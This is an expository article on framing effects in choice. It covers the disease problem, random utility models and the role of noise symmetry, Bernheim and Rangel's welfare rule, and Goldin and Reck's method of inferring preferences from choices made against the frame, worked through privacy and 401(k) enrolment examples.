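# Framing effects on choice probabilities and how to tell which frame reflects preferences

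## What framing does to choice probabilities

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by how the options are presented rather than by the options themselves. Psychologists and economists have studied these effects closely since the early 1980s because they conflict with standard theories of rational choice, under which a person who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when only the description changes. Framing effects also make it harder to infer people's preferences from their choices. If most people pick one option under one description and the other option under a different description, an observer has to decide which set of choices reflects their preferences, if either does.

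The best-known example is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students read how many people each programme might save, and a separate group of 155 read how many might die.

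| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" (22%) | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do (78%) |

Both rows offer the same pair of programmes. If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 of them leaves 400 dead, and the two gambles match in the same way. Neither majority is odd on its own, since each programme saves 200 people on average and the choice depends on one's attitude to risk. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that one can easily write down a utility function (a numerical scale of how good each outcome is) that favours the sure programme. It is just as easy to write one that favours the gamble. But no single function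 can favour the sure programme in one row and the gamble in the other, because utility depends on the outcomes, which are the same in both rows.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth more than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while the certain death of 400 is worse than a two-in-three chance that 600 die. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved moves the starting point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies", so people switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. According to Kühberger, hundreds of later studies have reported the effect. It persists across tasks and designs, though its size varies.

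### Options, frames and majorities

An option here is the set of outcomes the chooser might get, with their probabilities. A frame is any feature of the presentation that may affect what people choose but does not change the options, such as the wording, a default setting, the order of items on a menu or a "best-seller" badge. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the person's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies, which depends partly on the wording and partly on norms and habits. Economic models such as the one in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) treat the frame as part of the presentation itself, which is more useful here because an observer can see it and vary it.

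Some of what goes by the name of framing falls outside this definition. A politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget, and in doing so brings up different considerations; Kühberger follows the usual practice of calling this emphasis framing. People who answer differently in the two cases have not contradicted themselves. The puzzle is sharpest where the descriptions are equivalent, because there the principle of description invariance applies: equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to looking at two mountains, whose relative height should not appear to reverse when the viewer moves. (Whether the two versions of the disease problem really are equivalent is open to doubt, and McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that frames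 often convey information of their own.)

When people choose between x and y, they choose x with probability p_f(x, y) under frame f and p_g(x, y) under frame g. With only two options, p_f(x, y) and p_f(y, x) add up to one. A framing effect is any difference between p_f(x, y) and p_g(x, y). In the disease problem, x is the sure programme, f is the lives-saved wording and g is the deaths wording. Estimated from the observed shares, p_f(x, y) is about 0.72 and p_g(x, y) is about 0.22.

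That is a majority reversal, in which people choose x more than half the time under one frame and less than half the time under the other, so that p_f(x, y) > 1/2 > p_g(x, y). Reversals also occur outside hypothetical choices about epidemics. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one participant in ten played for real money. Some participants considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Others saw the same prospects with the probabilities of the two stages multiplied together, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30 option.

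Framing can shift choice probabilities without changing which option the majority chooses. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reanalyses an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech in which about 600 people said whether they would get vaccinated against COVID-19. When the preset answer was to have no appointment, 34.2% chose to stay unvaccinated, compared with 30.3% when the preset answer was to keep an existing appointment and 33.5% when there was no preset answer. The shares under the two defaults differed by about four percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce with some 200 people in each group, and a clear majority chose vaccination in all three groups.

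Whether a framing effect moves a choice probability across one half has little to do with the size of the effect. A fall from 95% to 55% is a huge effect but not a reversal, while a fall from 51% to 49% is a reversal that hardly anyone would notice. A reversal changes which option an observer would conclude people prefer, whereas a shift that stays above one half changes only how often people choose that option.

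### One person many times, or many people once

A figure such as 72% can describe one person who faces the same choice repeatedly and picks x 72% of the time (the individual reading), or many people who choose once each, 72% of whom pick x (the population reading). Cheung and Masatlioglu call these the intrapersonal and interpersonal perspectives. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, connect the population reading with a lack of data on individuals, where the observer knows how many people bought something but not who would buy what. The disease problem fits only the population reading, because each student answered only one version, and only once.

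The meaning of "prefers x" depends on whether the choices come from one person or a population. One person's liking for x and y may vary a little from one occasion to the next, and that person prefers x if they like it more on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, therefore identify preference with the sign of the mean utility difference between the options. In a population, everyone may have a steady preference, and the randomness may lie only in who happens to answer. The quantity to estimate is then the fraction of people who truly prefer x. Benkert and colleagues take this view of the vaccination data.

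One could also average utilities over a population, but the average can rank the options differently from the share of people who prefer each one. If 60 people in a hundred slightly prefer x and the other 40 strongly prefer y, x has the larger share, but y may well have the higher average utility. Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which is a strong assumption, while the share requires only that each person prefers one option to the other.

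Group shares also don't show which people would change their answers. If each student had a fixed answer to each version of the disease problem and the two groups were alike, the 72% and 22% shares for the sure programme imply that between 50% and 72% of the students would have chosen the sure programme under the lives-saved wording and the gamble under the deaths wording. The rest would have given the same answer to both versions or switched in the opposite direction, and an experiment with separate groups cannot distinguish these two cases.

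### Random utility

Economists usually describe variable choices with a random utility model, an idea that goes back to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Each option has a lasting utility, something random is added at the moment of choice, and the person takes whichever option is then ahead. In the notation of Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, the person chooses x over y if

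u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0,

where u(x) and u(y) are the lasting utilities and ε is a random term that is zero on average. The whole left-hand side is the momentary utility difference. Its sign settles the choice, and its mean, u(x) − u(y), carries the preference. On the population reading ε stands for differences between people instead of differences between moments.

Suppose, for example, that u(x) exceeds u(y) by 1 and ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and 4. The person picks x whenever ε is above −1, which happens five times in eight, so p(x, y) is 62.5%. If the gap in utility were 3, p(x, y) would be 87.5%. The person therefore chooses less consistently when the options are closer in utility.

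A frame can enter this model in more than one place, for example by adding to an option's utility. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's model, an option that a shop recommends or displays gets a nonnegative bonus on top of its ordinary utility. In the example, a bonus of 2 for y lowers the mean utility difference from 1 to −1 and the probability of choosing x from 62.5% to 37.5%. This is a majority reversal, even though u(x) and u(y) are unchanged.

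A frame may instead leave the mean alone and change the amount of noise, for example because one wording is harder to follow. If ε ranges from −10 to 10, the probability of x falls from 62.5% to 55%. It will not fall below one half however wide the range becomes, because symmetric noise spreads the utility difference equally to both sides of its mean. So if the noise is symmetric, a frame that merely makes people less careful can cause a shift but not a majority reversal. Without some such assumption about the noise, choice frequencies do not reveal which option has the higher mean utility.

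### Why the same person chooses differently

The formula does not explain where ε comes from. Randomness appears in experiments on perception as well as choice, as Strzalecki (2025) notes in *Random Utility*. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, sort theories of random choice into three classes: people's tastes may change from moment to moment, their tastes may be stable but they sometimes fail to pick the better option, or they may vary their answers on purpose, for instance to hedge.

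To test why people answer the same question differently, Agranov and Ortoleva had participants choose between lotteries and asked them the same questions three times. When other questions came in between, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions were consecutive, and participants knew it, 71% still did. Tastes should not change in a few seconds, and participants had nothing new to work out, so Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate. Of the participants who varied their answers to consecutive repetitions, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. The conclusion assumes, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, that moods and errors do not change between consecutive questions.

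*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* is largely a reply to Agranov and Ortoleva's finding that inconsistency was confined almost entirely to "hard" questions and that utility differences explained little beyond that. But their hard pairs all had very small utility differences and their easy pairs had large ones, with nothing in between, so the labels already indicated the size of the difference. In new experiments with many intermediate pairs, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people became less consistent as they came closer to indifference, which is what noise would produce. They also asked people how they would like to mix two lotteries, and the stated mixtures did not match how often the same people chose each lottery in repeated choices. When a coin flip cost money, participants took it only 4.5% of the time.

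Noise is the better-supported explanation when repetitions of a choice are spaced apart, as they usually are, but deliberate mixing remains hard to dismiss when they are immediate. The difference matters for framing because the random utility model treats a person's less frequent choice as a slip or a passing mood. If someone who picks x 60% of the time wants a 60–40 mixture, it makes little sense to ask which option they "really" prefer.

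### When a frame is preference-consistent

A frame is preference-consistent for a pair of options if the option people choose more often under that frame is the one they prefer. For one person who chooses repeatedly, frame f is preference-consistent if p_f(x, y) > 1/2 and u(x) > u(y), or if both inequalities are reversed. Here u excludes any bonus the frame adds. For a population, f is preference-consistent if more than half choose x and more than half prefer x, or if the same holds for y.

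This standard is easy to meet because it concerns only which option the majority chooses. If the vaccination choices with no preset answer showed people's true preferences, both defaults would be preference-consistent, even though one slightly overstates the share who would rather stay unvaccinated and the other understates it. The standard also does not require each person to choose well, since mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

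If people have a preference that stays the same from frame to frame, and they are not exactly divided, a majority reversal means that one frame is preference-consistent and the other is not. In the disease problem, either the 72% majority for the sure programme or the 78% majority for the gamble reflects what most people prefer. If people are exactly divided or have no settled preference between the programmes, neither majority does.

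## Why choice frequencies alone do not identify the right frame

A choice probability measures how often option x has a higher momentary utility than option y, but not how much higher. The mean utility difference, which represents the preference, depends on both.

Write D for the momentary utility difference, u(x) − u(y) + ε. Let p be the probability that the person chooses x, A the average size of x's lead on the occasions when x is ahead, and B the average size of y's lead when y is ahead. Because ε is zero on average, the mean of D is u(x) − u(y), and splitting the occasions into those two groups gives

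u(x) − u(y) = pA − (1 − p)B.

An observer who watches enough choices can learn p as precisely as they like, but never sees A or B. Option x has the higher mean utility if A/B is greater than (1 − p)/p, and y does if A/B is smaller. Since A and B can be any positive numbers, either ranking is possible for every p between 0 and 1. Even if the person chooses x 99% of the time, y has the higher mean utility if its average lead when it is ahead is more than 99 times x's average lead when x is ahead.

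*Time Will Tell*, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, extends this proof from one pair of options to any number of pairs at once. They start with an arbitrary utility function, which may even rank the options in the opposite order to the choice frequencies. For each pair, they then construct noise that averages zero and reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. When the lower-utility option wins, the noisy utility difference falls within a short range. On the other occasions, it is spread widely enough to make the noise average zero. Observing more repetitions or more pairs therefore doesn't help. They describe the result as well known among specialists but rarely stated.

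A 60% majority can mislead when the noise is lopsided by only 1.5 to 1, which may sound less far-fetched than 99 to 1. Assumptions about noise also matter in practice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman in which rival theories did better than expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, as long as the noise was assumed to have the same spread in every choice. Once Buschena and Zilberman let the spread vary, the rival theories no longer did better on the same data.

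When people in a population have steady preferences and two frames produce different choice shares, at least one frame has changed some people's choices. The shares don't show how many people each frame affected.

### A lottery that loses most choices but has the higher mean

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which the misleading kind of noise arises naturally. Option x is a lottery ticket that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and nothing otherwise, and option y is a sure payment of 1. Both pay 1 on average, so the choice depends only on the person's attitude to risk. The person values an amount z at z^α, where α varies from moment to moment, and avoids risk when α is below 1 but seeks it when α is above 1.

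The sure payment is always worth 1. The ticket is worth (1/20) × 20^α, or 20^(α − 1), so

D = 20^(α − 1) − 1,

which is positive when α is above 1. If α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4, the person takes the ticket 40% of the time and the sure payment 60% of the time.

The ticket still has the higher mean utility. Its utility is 0.83 below the sure payment's at the lowest value of α and 2.31 above it at the highest. The ticket is ahead 40% of the time, by about 0.93 on average, and behind 60% of the time, by about 0.54, so the mean of D is 0.4 × 0.93 − 0.6 × 0.54, or about +0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment. The person's taste for risk varies symmetrically around 0.9, but utility rises faster and faster as α increases, which skews D.

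The example depends on how we measure utility. Multiplying both utilities at a given moment by the same positive number changes no choice, but it does change how much that moment counts in the mean. If we instead value the ticket at the sure sum the person would accept for it at each moment, its average value is about 0.88, against 1 for the sure payment, so the mean agrees with the majority choice. The median doesn't have this problem because rescaling never changes which option is ahead. At the median α of 0.9, the sure payment is ahead on either scale. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the mean and see no obvious role for other summary statistics. That is reasonable if utilities are comparable from one moment to the next, but choices alone cannot establish that they are.

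### What symmetric noise adds

If the noise is symmetric, D has the same mean and median. When a person chooses x more than half the time, D is above zero more than half the time, so its median cannot be negative. Symmetry also rules out a median of zero, so u(x) is greater than u(y). Logit and probit, the statistical models economists most often fit to such choices, both assume symmetric noise, so under either model the option a person chooses more often is always the one they prefer.

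An even split is slightly harder to interpret. If D is +3 half the time and −1 the other half, its distribution is symmetric around +1, but the person still chooses each option equally often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the distribution of D have no gaps.

Econometricians often assume that the median of the noise is zero without restricting its mean. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, traces this approach to Charles Manski and shows how the one-half threshold depends on it. If the noise is below zero a fraction τ of the time, x has the higher utility when the person chooses it more than 1 − τ of the time. With a median of zero, τ and the threshold are both one half. In the lottery example, the noise around the mean is below zero about 62% of the time, so the threshold for the ticket is about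 38%, and the observed 40% is just above it. But nobody can work out τ from the choices.

The threshold can also move because people overlook options, as Komarova points out. Suppose someone notices only x 30% of the time and compares both options the rest of the time. With equal utilities and symmetric noise, they would choose x 65% of the time, so choosing it only 60% of the time would mean they prefer y. A "best-seller" badge could raise the threshold in this way without changing how much anyone likes either option.

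Leaving inattention aside, if noise is symmetric with mean zero, the mean of D is positive under a frame f where most choices go to x and negative under a frame g where most go to y. A fixed u(x) − u(y) cannot be both positive and negative, so one fixed preference with such noise in both frames cannot produce a majority reversal. Either the noise is skewed under at least one frame, or at least one frame shifts the mean. The median of D changes sign in either case, but whether the mean does too cannot be determined from the choices alone.

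Choices can sometimes show that noise is not symmetric, even when the frame stays the same. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a cycle, in which most choices favor x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the noise were symmetric, each majority would reveal a preference, but no utility function can rank three options in a circle. Skewed noise can produce such a cycle. Suppose the utilities of x, y and z are equally likely to be 2, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 2 or 0, 2, 1. Each option has a mean utility of 1, but x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x two-thirds of the time. Choices without a cycle do little to show that the noise is symmetric, because skewed noise can fit them too.

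### One pair of choice probabilities, four explanations

Suppose a person chooses x 60% of the time under frame f and 40% of the time under frame g. Under f, let D be +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Under g, let it be +2 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. The means are

- under f, 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2
- under g, 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2.

On average, the person likes x better by the same amount under both frames, but chooses x most of the time only under f. Under g, the person likes x better less often, but by a larger margin when they do. Only frame f is preference-consistent, because the majority choice under f matches the average preference.

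Other distributions give the same choice probabilities and a different verdict.

| What the frames do | D under f (x chosen 60%) | D under g (x chosen 40%) | u(x) − u(y) | Preference-consistent frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the noise only; person prefers x | +1 (60%) or −1 (40%) | +2 (40%) or −1 (60%) | +0.2 | f |
| Change the noise only; person prefers y | +1 (60%) or −2 (40%) | +1 (40%) or −1 (60%) | −0.2 | g |
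| g lowers the mean by 0.4 | Evenly spread from −0.8 to 1.2 | Evenly spread from −1.2 to 0.8 | +0.2 | f |
| f raises the mean by 0.4 | Evenly spread from −0.8 to 1.2 | Evenly spread from −1.2 to 0.8 | −0.2 | g |

If the frames change only the noise, D has the same mean under both, so an observer who could see D on every occasion would know which option the person prefers. Response times may help here because they carry some information about the size of D. If a frame moves the mean, the observer would also need to know what the person's utilities were before either frame affected them, because the last two rows have identical distributions and differ only in which frame distorted the utilities.

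Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem by a shift in the starting point. This shift moves the mean, but their explanation does not make either starting point the correct one.

In practice a frame may do both at once. Suppose a clearer description steadies the lottery chooser's taste for risk, so that α still averages 0.9 but varies only between 0.8 and 1.0. The mean of D falls from about +0.05 to about −0.25, because the person no longer has rare moments of strong enthusiasm for the ticket. The frame changed only the noise in the person's taste, but this also changed the mean of their utility. Most choices go to the sure payment before and after, so the majority choice doesn't show that the mean has changed sign.

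The two-point distributions in the table don't meet the formal definition of a random utility model in *Time Will Tell*, which requires a density without gaps. Smoothing them solves this. Under f, 40% of the probability is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the other 60% evenly between 0 and 4/3. Under g, 60% is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the other 40% evenly between 0 and 2.5. The choice probabilities are still 60% and 40%, and both means are still +0.2.

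### Why averaging the frames is not neutral

When it is unclear which frame is right, averaging across frames can still mislead. Researchers often average in this way by randomising a feature that they consider irrelevant, as Benkert and colleagues note. If half the participants in a survey see each version, the pooled result is the average of the two choice probabilities. In the example above, the average is 50%, which suggests that the person is indifferent, although they are not indifferent in any of the table's four rows.

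Averaging choice frequencies across the two frames does identify the preferred option in one important case, where the noise is symmetric and the same under both frames, and the frames shift the mean equally far in opposite directions. If the person prefers x, the preference and the shift act in the same direction under the frame that favours x and in opposite directions under the frame that favours y. The majority for x under the first frame is then larger than any majority for y under the second, so the average frequency of choosing x is above one half.

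Averaging treats the two frames as equally far from the truth, so it can fail whenever one frame distorts choices more than the other. In the earlier example, a bonus for y cut the probability of choosing x from 62.5% to 37.5%. The average is 50%, even though the person prefers x and the frame without the bonus had no distorting effect.

For a population, equal pushes are not enough either, because the number of people who switch depends on how many are close to indifference. Imagine 100 people whose preferences are as follows:

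- 25 strongly prefer x
- 30 mildly prefer x
- 5 mildly prefer y
- 40 strongly prefer y.

Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer x, and each frame sways everyone with a mild preference for the other option but nobody with a stronger one. In this example, 60 people choose x under the frame that favours x, and 25 choose it under the frame that favours y. The average is 42.5, which wrongly suggests that a majority prefers y. Benkert and colleagues conclude more generally that choice shares do not determine how many people prefer each option, even if the two frames are known to shift the point of indifference by equal amounts.

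The result also depends on which frames go into the average and how much weight each one gets. In the disease problem, weighting the two wordings equally gives an average of 47% for the sure programme, so a narrow majority favours the gamble. Suppose a researcher instead used two versions of the lives-saved wording and one of the deaths wording, and 72% chose the sure programme under each lives-saved version. The equal-weight average would then be 55%, and the majority would favour the sure programme, even though people's preferences do not depend on how many wordings a researcher tries.

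Averaging is least useful to someone who has to choose between the frames. If the true share lies exactly halfway between the two observed shares, and each frame moves people only towards the option it favours, then half of those who switch prefer x and half prefer y, so the two frames mislead equally many people. As Benkert and colleagues point out, the method makes the two frames equally good whatever the data. They can test whether the halfway point is close to the truth by comparing it with the choices of the group in their vaccination data that saw no preset answer.

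## The view that only choices which survive a change of frame count

One alternative to averaging across frames is to draw conclusions only where the frames agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) built a theory of welfare on this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. If someone chooses x under one frame and y under another, the rule ranks neither above the other.

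To apply the rule, an analyst has to separate frames from features of the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The moment of decision is a fact about the act of choosing and changes when someone else decides, so it belongs to the frame. The analyst may also exclude frames under which people misunderstand the options, and the remaining frames are the admissible ones. Excluding a frame can increase the number of pairs that the rule ranks but never reduce it.

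Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by people's choices themselves, whereas economists often treat choices as evidence of a separate preference. They therefore need not assume that such a preference exists. On this view, when people choose differently under different frames, there is no hidden answer that more data of the same kind would uncover. Their advice is to follow people's choices where these give clear guidance and otherwise to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

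The rule never ranks options in a circle. If it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, a person offered all three could not choose y with x available, z with y available, or x with z available. But they must choose one, so such a circle is impossible.

The rule also never overrules a choice. If a person picks x from a set of options under some admissible frame, the rule ranks nothing else in that set above x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks any pair that theirs leaves unranked. Ranking such a pair therefore requires setting aside some choice the person made under an admissible frame.

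### A version for choice probabilities

Bernheim and Rangel's rule considers what a person is willing to choose in each situation and ignores how often they choose it. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If choice is partly random, the rule hardly ever applies, because choosing y once in a hundred occasions is enough to prevent x from ranking above it. The natural counterpart for random choice replaces "never" with "less than half the time", so x is better than y if the probability of choosing x over y, p_f(x, y), is greater than 1/2 under every admissible frame f.

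This version ranks the options in the vaccination experiment, where between 66% and 70% of participants chose vaccination under each of the three presentations. But it can never rank the options in a majority reversal, because x fails the test under one frame and y fails it under the other. This holds for effects of any size, and observing more choices under the same two frames doesn't help. The analyst can get a ranking only by excluding one of the frames, which requires a reason to distrust it.

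Replacing "never" with "less than half the time" also has drawbacks. If someone picks x 60% of the time under every frame, the new version disregards the other 40% of their choices. This would be justified if the noise were symmetric, but the original rule needed no assumption about noise. The new version can also produce circular rankings, as it would in the earlier example of a cycle if the same majorities appeared under every frame.

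One could settle a reversal by going with whichever option people choose under most frames. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this as a "preponderance criterion" and see two problems with it. There is no natural way to count frames, because anyone can invent further variations of one, such as a second lives-saved wording. People may also understand their options best under an unusual frame.

### What a choice against the frame reveals

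One can apply the original rule to each person in a population separately. With two options and two frames, it ranks the options for exactly those people who would choose the same one under both frames. But most data show each person choosing under only one frame, so an observer cannot tell who these people are. *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to work out these people's preferences as a group.

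In their hypothetical running example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, it may do so only if the customer gives permission, and 40% do. Under an opt-out policy, it may do so unless the customer objects, and 65% do not object. The options are the same under both policies, but the opt-in choices suggest that most customers want to keep their data private, while the opt-out choices suggest that most do not mind sharing it.

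Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- Frame separability: which option a person prefers does not depend on the frame.
- Frame exogeneity: the frame a person sees is unrelated to what they would choose under either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: a person who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- Frame monotonicity: the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. No customer would share data under the opt-in policy but refuse under the opt-out policy.

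Consistent choosers are people who would choose the same option under both frames. Economists normally assume that everyone prefers what they choose, but this cannot be true of people whose choice changes with the frame. Goldin and Reck's third assumption is therefore that consistent choosers prefer what they choose, which keeps as much of the usual assumption as possible.

All four assumptions hold in a simple account of defaults. Some people consider only the preset option and so end up with it. The rest compare both options and take the one they prefer. Anyone who rejects the preset option must belong to the second group, and would have made the same choice if the other option had been the default.

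The same reasoning works without that particular account. Let x be sharing data, y keeping it private, f the opt-out policy, which favours x, and g the opt-in policy, which favours y. A customer who chooses x under g has chosen against the frame. By monotonicity, this customer would also choose x under f, so they are a consistent chooser, and by the consistency principle they prefer x. Conversely, every consistent chooser who prefers x would choose it under g. The share choosing x under g is therefore exactly the share of the population who are consistent and prefer x. In the same way, the share choosing y under f is the share who are consistent and prefer y. Because frame exogeneity makes the two groups of customers comparable, the shares can be added:

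share who are consistent = p_g(x, y) + p_f(y, x)

share of consistent choosers who prefer x = p_g(x, y) / [p_g(x, y) + p_f(y, x)].

In the example, 40% choose to share against the frame and 35% choose privacy against the frame. So 75% of customers are consistent, and about 53% of them (40/75) prefer to share their data.

| | Refuses under opt-in | Shares under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses under opt-out | 35% | 0% |
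| Shares under opt-out | 25% | 40% |

The 25% in the lower left cell follow the default both times. Their choices reveal nothing about what they prefer.

In the disease problem, the formula classes 50% of the students as consistent: the 22% who chose the sure programme under the deaths wording and the 28% who chose the gamble under the lives-saved wording. About 44% of these consistent students prefer the sure programme, so the deaths wording would be preference-consistent for this half of the students. The evidence is weak, though, because the standard error is about five percentage points by the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018), which puts an even split well within the range of sampling error.

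A little algebra shows how this method relates to averaging. The share of consistent choosers who prefer x equals

1/2 + (average share choosing x − 1/2) / (share who are consistent).

In the disease problem the average is 47%, three points below one half. Dividing that gap by 0.5 doubles it to six points, which gives 44%. The formula always puts the majority on the same side as a simple average of the two frames, but makes it larger. Goldin and Reck point out that this can matter in a referendum that needs more than a simple majority, because randomising the wording on the ballot would pull the result towards 50%. For an observer who only wants to know which of two frames to trust, the method picks the same option as averaging, but it also gives a reason for the answer and specifies a group of people for whom the answer is true.

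### If some people defy the frame

Frame monotonicity fails if, for example, some customers distrust the company and reject whatever it has preset. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. Because they choose against the frame, the formula wrongly counts them as consistent choosers. Random assignment puts half of them under each frame, so the formula counts half as preferring x and half as preferring y, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

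If 10% of customers were frame-defiers, only 30% would really prefer sharing consistently, and 25% would consistently prefer privacy. About 55% of consistent choosers (30/55) would then prefer sharing, instead of 53%. With 30% defiers, the figure would be 67% (10/15). Defiers can therefore make the majority among consistent choosers look smaller than it is, but they cannot reverse it.

Violations of monotonicity weaken conclusions about the whole population more. In the vaccination experiment, 34.2% and 30.3% chose to stay unvaccinated under the two defaults, but as many as 64.5% might prefer to stay unvaccinated if monotonicity fails. This would require 30.3% of people to refuse only when vaccination was the default and another 34.2% to refuse only when it was not, and everyone in both groups would have to prefer refusing. This is very implausible, but the choice shares alone don't rule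 it out. Goldin and Reck note that a majority can choose one option under both frames while a majority prefers the other. The choice-probability version of Bernheim and Rangel's rule would then give the wrong answer.

### From consistent choosers to the whole population

Under all four assumptions, the share of the population who prefer x must lie between the two observed shares. It is p_g(x, y) if none of the people who follow the frame prefer x, and p_f(x, y) if all of them do. In the privacy example, between 40% and 65% of customers prefer to share their data.

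In a majority reversal, the two shares lie on opposite sides of one half by definition, so these bounds never show what most people prefer. Finding that out requires knowing something about the people whose choices changed. Suppose 75% of customers are consistent, and 40% of all customers are consistent and prefer sharing. Then a majority of customers prefers sharing only if more than 40% of the inconsistent customers do.

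The simplest assumption is that consistent and inconsistent people have the same preferences, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. It might hold if following defaults were a personal trait unrelated to the choice at hand. But schooling could affect both whether people follow defaults and whether they mind sharing their data. In a Dutch survey experiment on pension contributions, de Bresser and Knoef found in *Different defaults affect different groups differently* that a default of suspending contributions for three years had the most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. A default of doubling contributions most affected impulsive people, but also affected patient people and people who did not procrastinate. Income and existing entitlements presumably also affect how much more someone wants to save.

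Consistency can depend on preferences more directly if people depart from a default only when it is worth the trouble. Those with more at stake are then more likely to be consistent, and people who prefer one option may have more at stake than those who prefer the other. In the earlier example of 100 people, each frame swayed only those with a mild preference for the other option, so the consistent choosers are the 65 people with strong preferences. Only 25 of them, or 38%, prefer x, compared with 55% of the whole population. The formula is right about the consistent choosers, but applying its result to everyone would get the majority preference wrong.

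One remedy is to estimate preferences separately for consistent choosers of the same age, income and so on, and to assume that inconsistent people with the same characteristics share those preferences. This works if the recorded characteristics account for any link between consistency and preference, but not if people with the same characteristics still differ in how much they have at stake.

Another approach is to change how strongly people respond to the frame without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this a decision quality instrument. Researchers might put some participants under time pressure or have them memorise a ten-digit number, or a company might simplify the form for opting out. The instrument must not make some people more consistent and others less so.

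Suppose, in the privacy example, that the company simplifies its privacy controls. Now 45% share their data under opt-in and 50% under opt-out.

| | Original controls | Simpler controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share data under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share data under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer sharing, as a share of all customers | 40% | 45% |
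| Share of consistent choosers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

The simpler controls make another 20% of customers consistent, but only a quarter of this group, or 5% of all customers, prefer sharing their data. This narrows the bounds on the share of all customers who prefer sharing to between 45% and 50%. At most half of all customers therefore prefer sharing, even though a majority of those who chose consistently under the original controls did.

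To estimate the preferences of the remaining 5%, a researcher would have to assume that the trend continues in some particular way. An instrument that changes few people's behaviour also gives very imprecise estimates. Some instruments could also change preferences. Time pressure, for instance, could make people more impatient as well as less careful, and a researcher would then mistake a change in what they want for a change in consistency. Goldin and Reck suggest checking for this in a similar choice without a framing effect, where the instrument should leave choices unchanged.

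The vaccination experiment offers a rare check on the assumption that the consistent choosers are typical, because one group saw no preset answer. Benkert and colleagues calculate from Goldin and Reck's formula that 31.5% of this group would stay unvaccinated. The actual share was 33.5%, which was closer to an estimate based on response times. But with about 200 people under each default, the formula's prediction has a standard error of between two and three percentage points. The default also affected so few people that any method confined to the range between 30.3% and 34.2% would have come close.

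### Enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck's 2018 working paper applies these methods to a large American health care and insurance firm whose records Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied earlier. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the firm's 401(k) pension plan. After that date the firm enrolled them automatically, with a contribution of 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Under both policies the firm added 50 cents for every dollar employees contributed, up to 6% of their salary.

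In the data, 49.1% of the 4,185 employees who joined before the change enrolled, compared with 85.9% of the 5,702 who joined after it. This is only narrowly a majority reversal, because 49.1% is little more than one standard error below one half.

The 49.1% who signed up under opt-in and the 14.1% who left under opt-out both chose against the frame. Adding the two gives the share of employees who choose consistently, 63.2%. Of these employees, 77.7% prefer to be enrolled. The standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so there is little doubt about what consistent choosers prefer if the four assumptions hold.

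The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about the other 36.8%.

| Assumptions | Inconsistent employees who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| First three only, without frame monotonicity | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four; consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolment | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
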